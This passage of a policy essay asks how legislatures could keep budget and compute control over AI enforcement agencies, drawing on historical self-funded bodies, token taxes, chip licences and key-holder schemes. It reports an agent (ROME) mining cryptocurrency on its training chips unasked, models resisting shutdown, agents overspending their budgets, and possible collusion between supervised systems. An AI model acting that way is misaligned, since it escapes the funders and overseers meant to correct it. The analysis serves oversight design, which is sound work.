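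In Pakistan and Egypt, the armed forces own businesses. Foundations linked to Pakistan's military make fertiliser and cement and have owned a bank, and the political scientist Ayesha Siddiqa estimated in 2007 that the military's private businesses were worth about £10 billion. Much of the profit pays for the welfare of former soldiers, so it isn't simply a second defence budget. But the businesses give officers a stake in the economy that elected governments have never managed to take away.

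Nobody outside Egypt's army knows how much it earns. President Sisi, a former general, said in 2016 that the army's businesses made up at most 2 percent of the economy, while some outside estimates reach 40 percent. In 2011, when Egypt was short of foreign currency, the army said it had lent the central bank $1 billion. A government that borrows from its army can't credibly threaten to cut the army's budget. The International Monetary Fund has pressed Egypt since 2022 to reduce the military's role in business and publish more about it, with limited results.

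### Police who keep what they seize

American police can seize money and property they suspect is connected to a crime, often without a conviction, and in many states they keep much of the proceeds. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against the practice, counted at least $68.8 billion in state and federal forfeitures between 2000 and 2019. This is a small sum next to what the country spends on police, and city councils still pay officers' wages. But some departments have come to rely on forfeiture for equipment and overtime, and councils have less say over how departments spend that money.

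The larger problem is that keeping seized cash gives a department a reason to look for more, even if its council would rather have it investigate burglaries. New Mexico removed this incentive in 2015 by requiring a criminal conviction and sending the proceeds to the state's general fund. Albuquerque nevertheless kept its own vehicle forfeiture programme, which helped pay its staff's salaries, until 2018. That year, a federal judge found that this gave officials an unconstitutional incentive to seize property. Police in many other states can get around stricter local rules by working with federal agencies, which return up to 80 percent of the proceeds.

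Forfeiture is the closest of these cases to what an AI enforcer might do. When an enforcer stops a system for breaking the rules, somebody has to decide what happens to that system's chips and money. If the enforcer or its agency keeps them, it can grow by finding more violations.

### Agencies that legislatures exempted on purpose

Legislatures sometimes choose to give up the yearly vote on an agency's funding. The usual example is a central bank, which a government might be tempted to use to create money before an election. The US Federal Reserve pays its costs from the interest on its investments and normally sends what is left to the Treasury. It has been making losses, and it stopped those payments in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). It keeps operating because it can create the money it spends. Congress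 can't shut it down by withholding money, but it can change the Federal Reserve's powers by law, and the Senate confirms its governors.

Congress gave a weaker form of this independence to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which it created in 2010 to police lenders. The bureau's director requests money from the Federal Reserve each quarter, up to a yearly cap, and the appropriations committees may not review the amount. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, ruling that an appropriation law must identify the source and purpose of the money but doesn't have to expire each year.

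The bureau was less protected than its critics had feared. In 2025 Congress cut that year's cap from $823 million to $446 million by changing one percentage in the formula. The bureau had already requested and received $494 million, which was more than the new cap. Its acting director, OMB's Russell Vought, then stopped requesting money and spent the bureau's savings, which were $115 million at the end of September 2025. At the $145 million a quarter that Vought later requested, those savings would have lasted about two and a half months.

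Vought relied on a Justice Department opinion that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and there were none. In December 2025 a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, called this a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune, 2025). She read the law as covering everything the Federal Reserve earns (American Banker, *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding*, 2026). Vought asked for the money in January, in a letter quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*. In March a judge in California permanently barred the bureau from relying on the opinion (Goodwin, *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory*, 2026). The order to keep requesting funds has no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026).

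The bureau's funding protected it from a yearly vote, but not from a new statute or a director who wanted to close it. A legislature that funded an AI enforcer the same way would keep real control as long as it could lower the cap and the enforcer's savings were small. The official who requests the funds would also have a lot of power over the enforcer, and might use that power against the legislature's wishes.

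### A Pentagon account for buying shares

The Senate's defence policy bill for 2027 would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy stakes in companies that produce critical minerals, chemicals and batteries, but not fund itself from the returns. The money for the purchases would come from a new Department of Defense Equity Investment Account, which Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* calls a "slush fund".

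That description is wrong about where the money comes from. The bill's text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), allows only appropriated money into the account. If the office sells a stake, the proceeds go to the Treasury and the office may not spend them. The office could put no more than $500 million into one company and could not take board seats or votes, and its authority would end in 2037. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026), the bill authorises $250 million for the first year, which appropriators would still have to approve.

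The rule about proceeds covers only sales, although the bill also allows investments that pay the government a share of a company's revenue. Those payments should be covered by a more general law, which since 1849 has required federal officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury unless Congress makes an exception. This law does roughly the same job for the whole US government as the Consolidated Fund does for Britain's.

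The Pentagon has already used existing powers to take a $400 million stake in a rare-earths producer and a $1 billion stake in a rocket motor business, according to Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). The bill would make the Pentagon show Congress the terms of past deals and stop it from buying shares through a second fund. DeHaven (2026), in *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*, objects that such safeguards make a bad practice permanent, and that the government will favour companies it partly owns. That worry about how the Pentagon would use its shares is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon could fund itself with them.

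The account's prospects are uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version. In *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power*, Mueller (2026) cites a person familiar with the process, who said in September that Congress had already turned down proposals to let the office take equity stakes.

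### What AI agents have earned so far

AI agents can already hold and spend money. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a protocol that lets software pay for online services without a person approving each purchase. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it, so an AI system could control money that legally belongs to someone else.

People have given agents real money to see what the agents do with it. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The company Nof1 had six models trade cryptocurrency in a contest, Alpha Arena. A software engineer gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet and the goal of making a million dollars.

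| Agent | Money at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop, spring 2025 | About $1,000 | Worth less than $800 after about a month |
| Alpha Arena, October–November 2025 | $10,000 for each model | The best gained about 22 percent; four of the six lost money, the worst about 63 percent |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | About $50,000 in cryptocurrency | Gave a stranger tokens worth at least $250,000 on paper, by mistake |

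People supplied all of the starting money, and the results in the first two cases leave out the cost of running the models. Lobstar Wilde's tokens had value because people were speculating on the agent's fame, so their price is little evidence of whether it could do useful work. Anthropic's shop later did better with newer models and better tools, and mostly stopped losing money. Today's models are much more capable than those in the table and would probably earn more, but none of these agents came close to covering its own costs.

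An agent would need far less money to stay running than to work as an enforcer. Suppose one copy of a large model needs eight chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each. Running it would cost about $14,400 a month, which a capable agent might well earn by selling software or advice. But if monitoring takes a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors, an enforcer watching systems that use $10 billion of computing a year would need about $2 billion a year. An enforcer that lost its grant might be able to keep a copy of itself running somewhere, but it would have trouble doing its job.

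Competition would make it harder to earn the difference. If it pushes AI wages down to the cost of compute, as Davidson thinks it may, a copy working full time could cover its own compute costs but would have nothing left to fund a copy doing enforcement. To raise $2 billion a year, an enforcer would need something its competitors lacked, such as a monopoly, valuable property or the power to make others pay. The Mamluks and the East India Company could collect taxes, and an enforcer might have the power to shut down other systems.

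### Companies that AI systems run

Agents may soon have a more secure way to hold property. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could own assets, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The human owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the law would recognise the company's actions only if they carried that certificate. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

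The proposal is meant to make it easier to hold AI systems responsible. When an agent causes harm, investigators may not be able to tell which of many copies caused it or who was in charge. The certificate would lead them to a company with a publicly identified owner. Many American states, though, let people set up a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. Arbel and colleagues also expect the A-corp to behave better because it has assets to lose. Its AI managers would need money, energy and above all compute to achieve anything, so they would try to avoid fines and be careful about which other systems they trusted with the company's assets.

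The same assets that make a company fear a fine could also let it pay its own bills when a funder refuses, which would weaken the budget as a control. This matters less for an AI system that runs a shop, since nobody funds it by vote anyway. But an enforcer that owned as many chips as an A-corp would be in much the same position as Egypt's army. A registered human owner would help only if that owner could take the assets back, and a ministry that liked having its own income might not want to. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal design but don't offer evidence that any AI system has yet built up wealth in this way.

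### Spare compute and help from other systems

An enforcer could also gain spare compute from an unchanged grant. The compute needed for a given task tends to fall as software improves. If it halves every year and the legislature keeps the grant the same, by the third year the enforcer needs only a quarter of its compute for the original work. The rest is available for uses that no one has voted on.

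Spare compute is harder to save than money, because an hour of unused chip time is gone. Its value lasts only if someone sells it or uses it to make something that lasts. At the turn of 2026, a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had used some of the chips it was running on to mine cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had asked it to. The company discovered the activity through security alerts, and the team did not report any large sum. Still, the case shows that an AI system can, on its own, turn compute granted for one purpose into a possible source of income.

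Help from other AI systems would be harder for a funder to see, because it might never pass through a bank account. A system that the enforcer supervises could offer it chip time in return for leniency. Copies of the same model might also help each other without asking for anything in return, if they shared the same aims. The evidence for this is thin. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models resisted being shut down more often when told that no other copy of them existed. They take this as a sign that at least some models treat the survival of a copy as partly their own, but it doesn't show that copies would give each other resources.

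### How far the history applies to AI enforcers

In most of these cases, a body with its own income still needed something from a lawmaker. The East India Company needed its charter, Chile's army needed a law that made Codelco pay, and the CFPB needs the cap to stay where it is. An AI enforcer would need chips, electricity and a legal right to act against other systems. As long as people own the data centres and the courts still work, a legislature can make it illegal to supply an enforcer whose grant has lapsed. This would be a stronger check than refusing it money, but it would be weak if the enforcer decided which data centres could operate, because the suppliers would then depend on it.

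People inside self-funded bodies have also wanted the money. Officers wanted estates and pensions, and police departments wanted equipment. An AI enforcer may have no such motive, and a well-aligned one might report a surplus and return it. But the officials who run it would still have reasons to like income that the legislature can't cut. An agency that funds its AI enforcer from fines or seized chips therefore seems a more likely early problem than an enforcer that secretly starts a business. The agency could do this even if the AI did exactly what it was told.

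The comparison with the Mamluks is weaker when it comes to force, because an AI system that only inspects and halts other software could not kill a ruler the way the Mamluks could kill a sultan. It could still do serious harm by halting systems that hospitals and banks rely on, or by choosing not to halt a dangerous one. A legislature that tried to take away the system's income would have to consider that risk, as Egypt's sultans had to consider what their officers might do.

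The most worrying difference is in costs. Armies and wars are expensive, and lawmakers often regained control when a self-funded body ran out of money, as Charles I did in 1640 and the East India Company did in 1772. But the cost of running an AI system at a given level of ability has been falling quickly. In the formula for *T*, a falling *c* means that the same savings last longer each year, and that even a small outside income may eventually cover all of the enforcer's costs. This might not happen if the systems that the enforcer supervises multiply as fast as computing gets cheaper. If it does happen, the enforcer may never run short of money, so the legislature can't rely on a shortage to regain control.

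## What would keep the budget in human hands?

If an AI enforcer never runs short of money, its funders need another way to limit it. People who take a third position in the dispute over spending think funders can have one, but only if they set it up early. They accept that ordinary adoption of AI could leave humans in control in name only. They want legislatures to put checks into tax law, chips and budget procedures while voters still have influence and refusing to fund an AI system would still do little harm. Some of these checks would also take years to build.

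A check helps if it makes the government answer to the people, makes it bearable to refuse, gives legislators independent advice, keeps payments in line with the vote, or stops enforcers from getting their own resources. But some of the most popular proposals would mainly provide income.

### A tax on tokens

Developers usually charge for AI language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. A token tax would add a levy to that charge. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a 10 percent tax, under which a company that bills $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

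Irwin and colleagues accept the rentier-state argument, so they want governments to pass the tax before they depend on AI revenue and lose the incentive to pass it. But they suggest phasing the tax in only when AI profits reach transformative levels, to avoid discouraging investment. A legislature could do both by passing the law now and delaying collection until profits reach that level. A later government could still repeal the law before collection begins, so passing it early helps only if voters keep enough influence to defend it.

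The tax would be hard to collect, because only the developer sees everything a model generates. A developer could under-report its tokens or leave out the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies whose machines run the models keep an independent count. Where that fails, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two, so for now a government would need audits, which raise difficulties over trade secrets. A business that ran an open model on its own chips might avoid the tax altogether.

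Critics also doubt that tokens are a sensible thing to tax. Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports the objections that developers decide how to divide text into tokens and that token prices have fallen roughly two-hundred-fold a year. A fixed charge per token would soon be far too high or too low. A percentage tax avoids that problem but raises less money as prices fall, unless people buy many more tokens. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computing, because the tax on a thousand tokens would stay the same even if the developer halved the computing used to produce them. With a percentage tax, this is true only if the price also stays the same.

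A bigger problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid distorting business investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it bought, even though the loss of wage taxes is one of the main reasons for the proposal.

Wossnig's own model suggests that countries which import their AI should tax AI companies' local sales, or payments going abroad, rather than tokens or compute. Much of the lasting profit leaves such a country as licence fees, worth about an eighth of output even on cautious assumptions, and token and compute taxes largely miss it. The disagreement with Irwin and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, since a tax set as a percentage of what local customers pay is close to a tax on local sales.

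Even a well-designed token tax would do more to give citizens income than control. It would make the government rely more on AI revenue, which is what Irwin and colleagues fear. People would pay the tax as part of the price of AI services, so, like other indirect taxes, it would probably do little to make the government accountable.

A tax on AI could pay for human oversight. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give this as one of the three main reasons to tax AI, and point out that the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority even when other AI laws would stall in the Senate. They want the tax to give regulators a steady income, but a legislature that wanted to keep control would put the money in its general account and vote on it each year. If the tax paid an AI enforcer directly, the enforcer would have own-source revenue (income it could spend without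 a vote), which would grow as people used more AI.

### Half the shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), a bill U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the public half of every large AI company. A company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100 to the government. The government would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders couldn't keep a majority through shares with extra votes.

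Citizens would own the shares, but a commission of seven would vote them. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Members would serve five years, no more than four could come from one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would choose as many directors on each company's board as the citizens' shares allowed, and would publish its votes at least quarterly. These directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

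*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". With half the votes, the commission could block most decisions but not impose any. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a campaign platform from Abdul for Senate, would go a little further by having the public appoint or elect a bare majority of each board.

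Sanders also says that the public must be able to slow AI down. The bill protects competition by forbidding the commission to coordinate the competitive behaviour of rival companies, but this might also stop the commission from voting for the same slowdown at several companies at once.

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to Sanders's office. A payout of 5 percent would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 a person. Congress would have to appropriate this money, so it would keep control of the payout. But the commission's own costs would come directly from the fund, so Congress could not restrain the commission by refusing to pay for it.

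Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but think public ownership would give AI companies more influence over the government. If the chipmaker Nvidia doubled in value, the fund's stake would too, so its managers would have the same reason as private investors to want Nvidia to sell more chips. Norway's fund owns large stakes in oil companies and doesn't seem to have made them greener. The bill requires the commission to promote safety and fair competition, but it also lists financial solvency among the goals, and a Congress used to spending $350 billion a year would not want share prices to fall. The bill would give seven commissioners some control over AI companies, while citizens would get income and a reason to want those companies to grow.

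Sanders and Schneier would rather tax data centres' energy use and have governments build public AI models to compete with private ones. Switzerland already has one, Apertus, which public researchers trained on public computers. It can't match the best commercial models, but outsiders can see how it was built.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says companies might challenge it as unconstitutional. R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes it as government control of computing in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. But the idea behind the bill has wider support. Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed public wealth funds, and President Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes with AI companies.

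### Compute that runs out

Taxes and shares act on the companies that own AI, but funders can control an AI system directly by controlling its compute. Arbel and colleagues compare compute to food, except that an AI agent can always use more of it, by running more copies or reasoning for longer, and can do nothing without it.

An expiring compute grant would work like a yearly appropriation. The funder allows a stated amount of computing for a stated period, and the permission lapses unless people renew it. Software already does this on a small scale. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that do AI research, a separate authorisation service tracks each agent's budget. When the budget runs out, the agent can't take any more actions that cost money, and any training run in progress stops.

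It matters that something outside the agent counts the spending. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) found that agents often overspent when the only control was a limit stated in their instructions. Training that penalized overspending taught them to keep to a budget, even one of a size they had not seen before. But a funder that relied on this training would still be trusting the agent to limit its own spending.

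Several research groups want to build the limit into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set number of operations. After that, the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets a new licence. An authority can therefore cut off a user by not renewing the licence. This suits a legislature because anyone who wanted the system to continue would have to win a vote.

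| Control on compute | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software that meters an agent's budget | Exists | Whoever runs the software can change it |
| People who can disconnect a data centre | Exists | They may not dare to, or may come to need AI to run the site |
| Licences on today's chips, through a firmware update | Proposal | Very unlikely to withstand a government that wants to break it |
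| Licences built into new chips | Proposal | Needs chipmakers' cooperation, probably a law or treaty, and years to replace old chips |

The judgment on today's chips comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which suggests adding cameras and other ways to detect tampering. It also notes that a chip can renew its licence without an internet connection, because someone can bring the new licence on a drive. For new chips, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects that manufacturers would have to add the feature and that regulations or treaties would have to require it. The best argument for starting early is that a law passed in a crisis wouldn't add the feature to chips already installed.

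People can keep custody of buildings and power without new technology, but governments could lose it through neglect. Operators would need to be able to shut a site down by hand, without any AI system's agreement. A human-run body separate from the enforcer would also have to license the data centres the enforcer uses.

### How much should keep running after a refusal?

A licence doesn't have to stop everything. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could always allow a basic set of safe actions. A legislature could then choose the reversion point, but Romer and Rosenthal's budget model and Cox's formula for Parliament's threat imply opposite choices for it. Suppose an enforcer now receives 100, and the legislature wants to keep spending 100 on it but can end the grant in a year.

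| Amount that continues after a refusal | Largest budget the enforcer's agency can win | Strength of the legislature's threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 91% |
| 40 | 160 | 55% |
| 60 | 140 | 36% |
| 80 | 120 | 18% |

A generous floor protects the legislature from a bad bargain, but it also protects the enforcer from the legislature. The solution is to have someone else provide the floor. If a separate service run by people could provide work worth 60 to the legislature, a refusal would leave the public with that service and the enforcer with nothing. The agency could then get at most 140, and the threat would be back at 91 percent.

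Human staff who can run a reduced service are therefore worth paying for even if AI does the work better, but they have to stay in practice. In Sahoo's model with hiring added, regular practice removes the yearly loss from disuse. With practice, an institution that delegates everything and restores 5 percent of its missing skill a year keeps about 38 percent of its original capacity instead of 23 percent. The rates are assumptions, but the results suggest that practice is a cheap addition to hiring.

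One way to practise is a rehearsed cut-off, in which the funder switches the AI off for a short time and people do the essential work without it. Netflix has long used a program that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers can find weak points before they cause a real failure. No government is known to do this with AI that runs public services. Legislators would also learn from a rehearsal what losses a refusal would cause, which they would otherwise have to guess or ask the agency about. In the earlier example of an economy that gets 80 percent of its output from AI, stopping the enforcer for a day would reduce a yearly output of 1,000 by about 1.1. However, a one-day rehearsal can't reveal problems that take weeks to appear, and an agency that knew the date could prepare for it.

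### Niu's four counter-measures

Being able to refuse is of little use to legislators who can't tell when they should. Niu, who described how secretaries came to rule for Chinese emperors, proposes four ways to keep approval from becoming a formality. They are meant to make it hard for an AI system to hide what it has done, and they don't depend on the system being well aligned.

Niu would require an AI system that prepares a document to record what it used, what it found but rejected, and what it cut for length, with a standard reason for each omission. A parliament could use this record to see whether the finance ministry's system kept rejecting one region's bids. Niu also wants to delay high-stakes approvals by requiring the official to first ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down reasons.

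The other two measures concern who judges the system. An independent safety team would decide whether it may go into use, and would have to show a record of cases it had delayed or blocked. Niu cites an American health algorithm that used the cost of past care to measure how ill people were, and so gave sicker Black patients too low a priority until outside researchers noticed. An enforcer could go wrong in the same way if its agency measured success by the number of violations found. Under the second measure, every important draft would come with a written case against it, and whoever decided between the two would have to record how they did so.

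These measures would help most with preparing the budget and somewhat with carrying it out, but they wouldn't make refusal easier. Niu has not tested them. They would also slow decisions down, and Niu expects private companies to avoid them for that reason unless governments require them in regulations and purchasing rules. The written objections could become a ritual, like the registers Sahoo warned about, in which objections almost never change anything. A legislature could check for this by counting how often an objection changed a decision.

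A rival forecast gives legislators something to compare with the official one, but only if different mistakes go into it. Suppose two systems each have a typical error of 2 percent of revenue. If *q* is the correlation between their errors, the typical gap between the forecasts is

$$2\%\times\sqrt{2(1-q)}$$

With unrelated errors (*q* = 0), the gap is about 2.8 percent, and a large mistake by one system will usually show up. With *q* = 0.9, the gap is only 0.9 percent, so the two systems can agree closely while both are badly wrong. A public model such as Apertus, a simple statistical forecast and a few economists working without AI would probably make more varied mistakes than a second commercial model, even if each was less accurate.

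### A budget year for an AI enforcement agency

An invented example shows how these measures could work together. A country has an AI enforcement agency that costs £1 billion a year, mostly for compute. It also has a human inspectorate, funded by a separate three-year grant of £150 million a year. The budget year starts on 1 April.

| When | Who acts | What they do | If they refuse or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
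| September | The agency's director | Signs a budget request that AI drafted, with a list of the options it rejected | Parliament's budget office writes the request |
| October | Parliament's budget office | Publishes its own estimate, from a different system and from staff working without AI | Parliament postpones the vote |
| November | The inspectorate | Takes over for one day, on a date the agency doesn't know | Parliament pays to fix the failures before it considers more AI |
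| February | Members of parliament | Wait two weeks after the final draft, then amend it and vote on money and compute separately | The grant ends on 31 March |
| Each quarter | Three of five key-holders | Sign a licence for a quarter of the year's compute | The agency's chips stop, and a court decides within a week whether the refusal was lawful |
| After March | The national auditor | Examines every large payment and a random sample of the agency's decisions | Members cut the next grant of anyone who withheld records |

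The five key-holders are the speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition, the auditor, a judge and the head of the budget office. They must follow the vote and may not decide policy. A technician carries the signed licence into the data centre on a drive.

The agency can't save money or own chips. The treasury owns the chips and lends them to the agency, and all fines and seized equipment go to the general account. The agency and its AI may not accept compute from the companies they supervise. Parliament sets the compute grant from scratch each year, based on the inspections it wants, so that better software doesn't leave the agency with spare compute. Without savings or outside income, the agency can't keep running if parliament refuses to fund it.

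Suppose members vote no in February because the auditor found that the AI had been ignoring violations by one large company. The system can't simply stop at midnight on 31 March with cases half finished. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) works out this problem for a computing budget, and concludes that the budget must hold back enough money and time for an orderly shutdown. If spending so far is *S*, a day costs *k* and a handover takes *δ* days, the agency may carry on with normal work only while

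$$S+k\delta\le B\quad\text{and}\quad t+\delta\le d$$

Here *B* is the grant, *t* is today's date and *d* is the date the grant ends. The agency spends about £2.7 million a day and needs three days for the handover, so it has to start closing down on 28 March, or earlier if it has only £8.2 million left.

From 1 April the inspectorate checks the most dangerous AI systems itself. Any system that passed its last inspection may run unchanged for another 90 days, while new systems and major updates have to wait. Most of the economy therefore keeps running, unlike in the earlier example, where AI could not run without the enforcer. Within the 90 days, parliament can fund a repaired version of the AI, buy a different one or hold another vote to extend the permission.

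The 90-day period is risky because a system that was safe in March might be misused in May, and a small human staff might not notice. A shorter period would reduce the risk but make members more reluctant to refuse.

### Objections to the design

The inspectorate alone adds 15 percent to the cost of enforcement and would seem wasteful in most years. It is valuable because it lets members refuse on weaker evidence. If the standby arrangements kept three-quarters of the halted work going in the earlier example, a refusal would cost 100 instead of 400, and members could act on a 10 percent suspicion instead of waiting for 40 percent. That is a large gain if enforcers sometimes go wrong, but otherwise it is an expensive precaution.

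States without such checks might pull ahead. That risk is smaller with yearly votes and quarterly licences than with human approval of each decision, because the enforcer can work at full speed between renewals. Delays and rehearsals take time, so a government would have to reserve them for the most important decisions. Chip licences are more vulnerable to competition, because a country that makes its own chips can leave out the licensing, and buyers may prefer chips that no foreign government can switch off.

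Token taxes also face pressure from abroad. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and suggest that a group such as the European Union could resist better than one country. None of these answers would persuade a government that thought it was in a race for survival.

The people who hold the keys to the chips could become a new centre of power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through each chip, suggests that chips could require approval from several independent bodies. The protection depends heavily on how many must approve. If an outsider has a 10 percent chance of gaining control over each of five key-holders, independently of the rest, the chance of controlling enough of them is about 41 percent when any one can approve, but 0.001 percent when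 all five must.

| Signatures needed | Chance the outsider can issue a licence | Chance the outsider can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a scheme in which a licence from any one of several governments would be enough. That would protect users from being cut off by a hostile government, but it would also let any one of those governments keep an AI system running after all the others had refused. Requiring signatures from three of five key-holders is safer against both dangers, provided the key-holders are independent. If one president appointed all five, the true risk could be close to 10 percent however many signatures were required. The chip's designers and manufacturers also have to be trustworthy, because a hidden flaw could make every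 signature irrelevant.

The hardest objection to meet is that people may come to approve spending out of habit. After ten good years, members may renew the grant without reading anything, and the key-holders will sign whatever arrives. Requiring more approvals would probably make this worse. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a similar problem with AI agents, where narrow permissions produce more approval requests and broad ones give the agent power it doesn't need. They propose that an agent start with little authority and temporarily borrow more, within limits its owner sets and against a budget that refills. A budget that refilled by itself would defeat the purpose for an enforcer, but the rest of the idea could help. Members would set the outer limits and make a few large decisions a year, while software handled small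 requests within those limits.

Parliament could also make routine approval harder by varying what it examines. Each year it could choose one part of the agency's work at random, fund it for only three months, and require a fresh case before granting the rest of the year's money. The agency couldn't know in advance which part it would have to defend, and members would have to make at least one decision themselves. A fixed quota of refusals would be a mistake, because the agency would learn to include a few requests it didn't mind losing.
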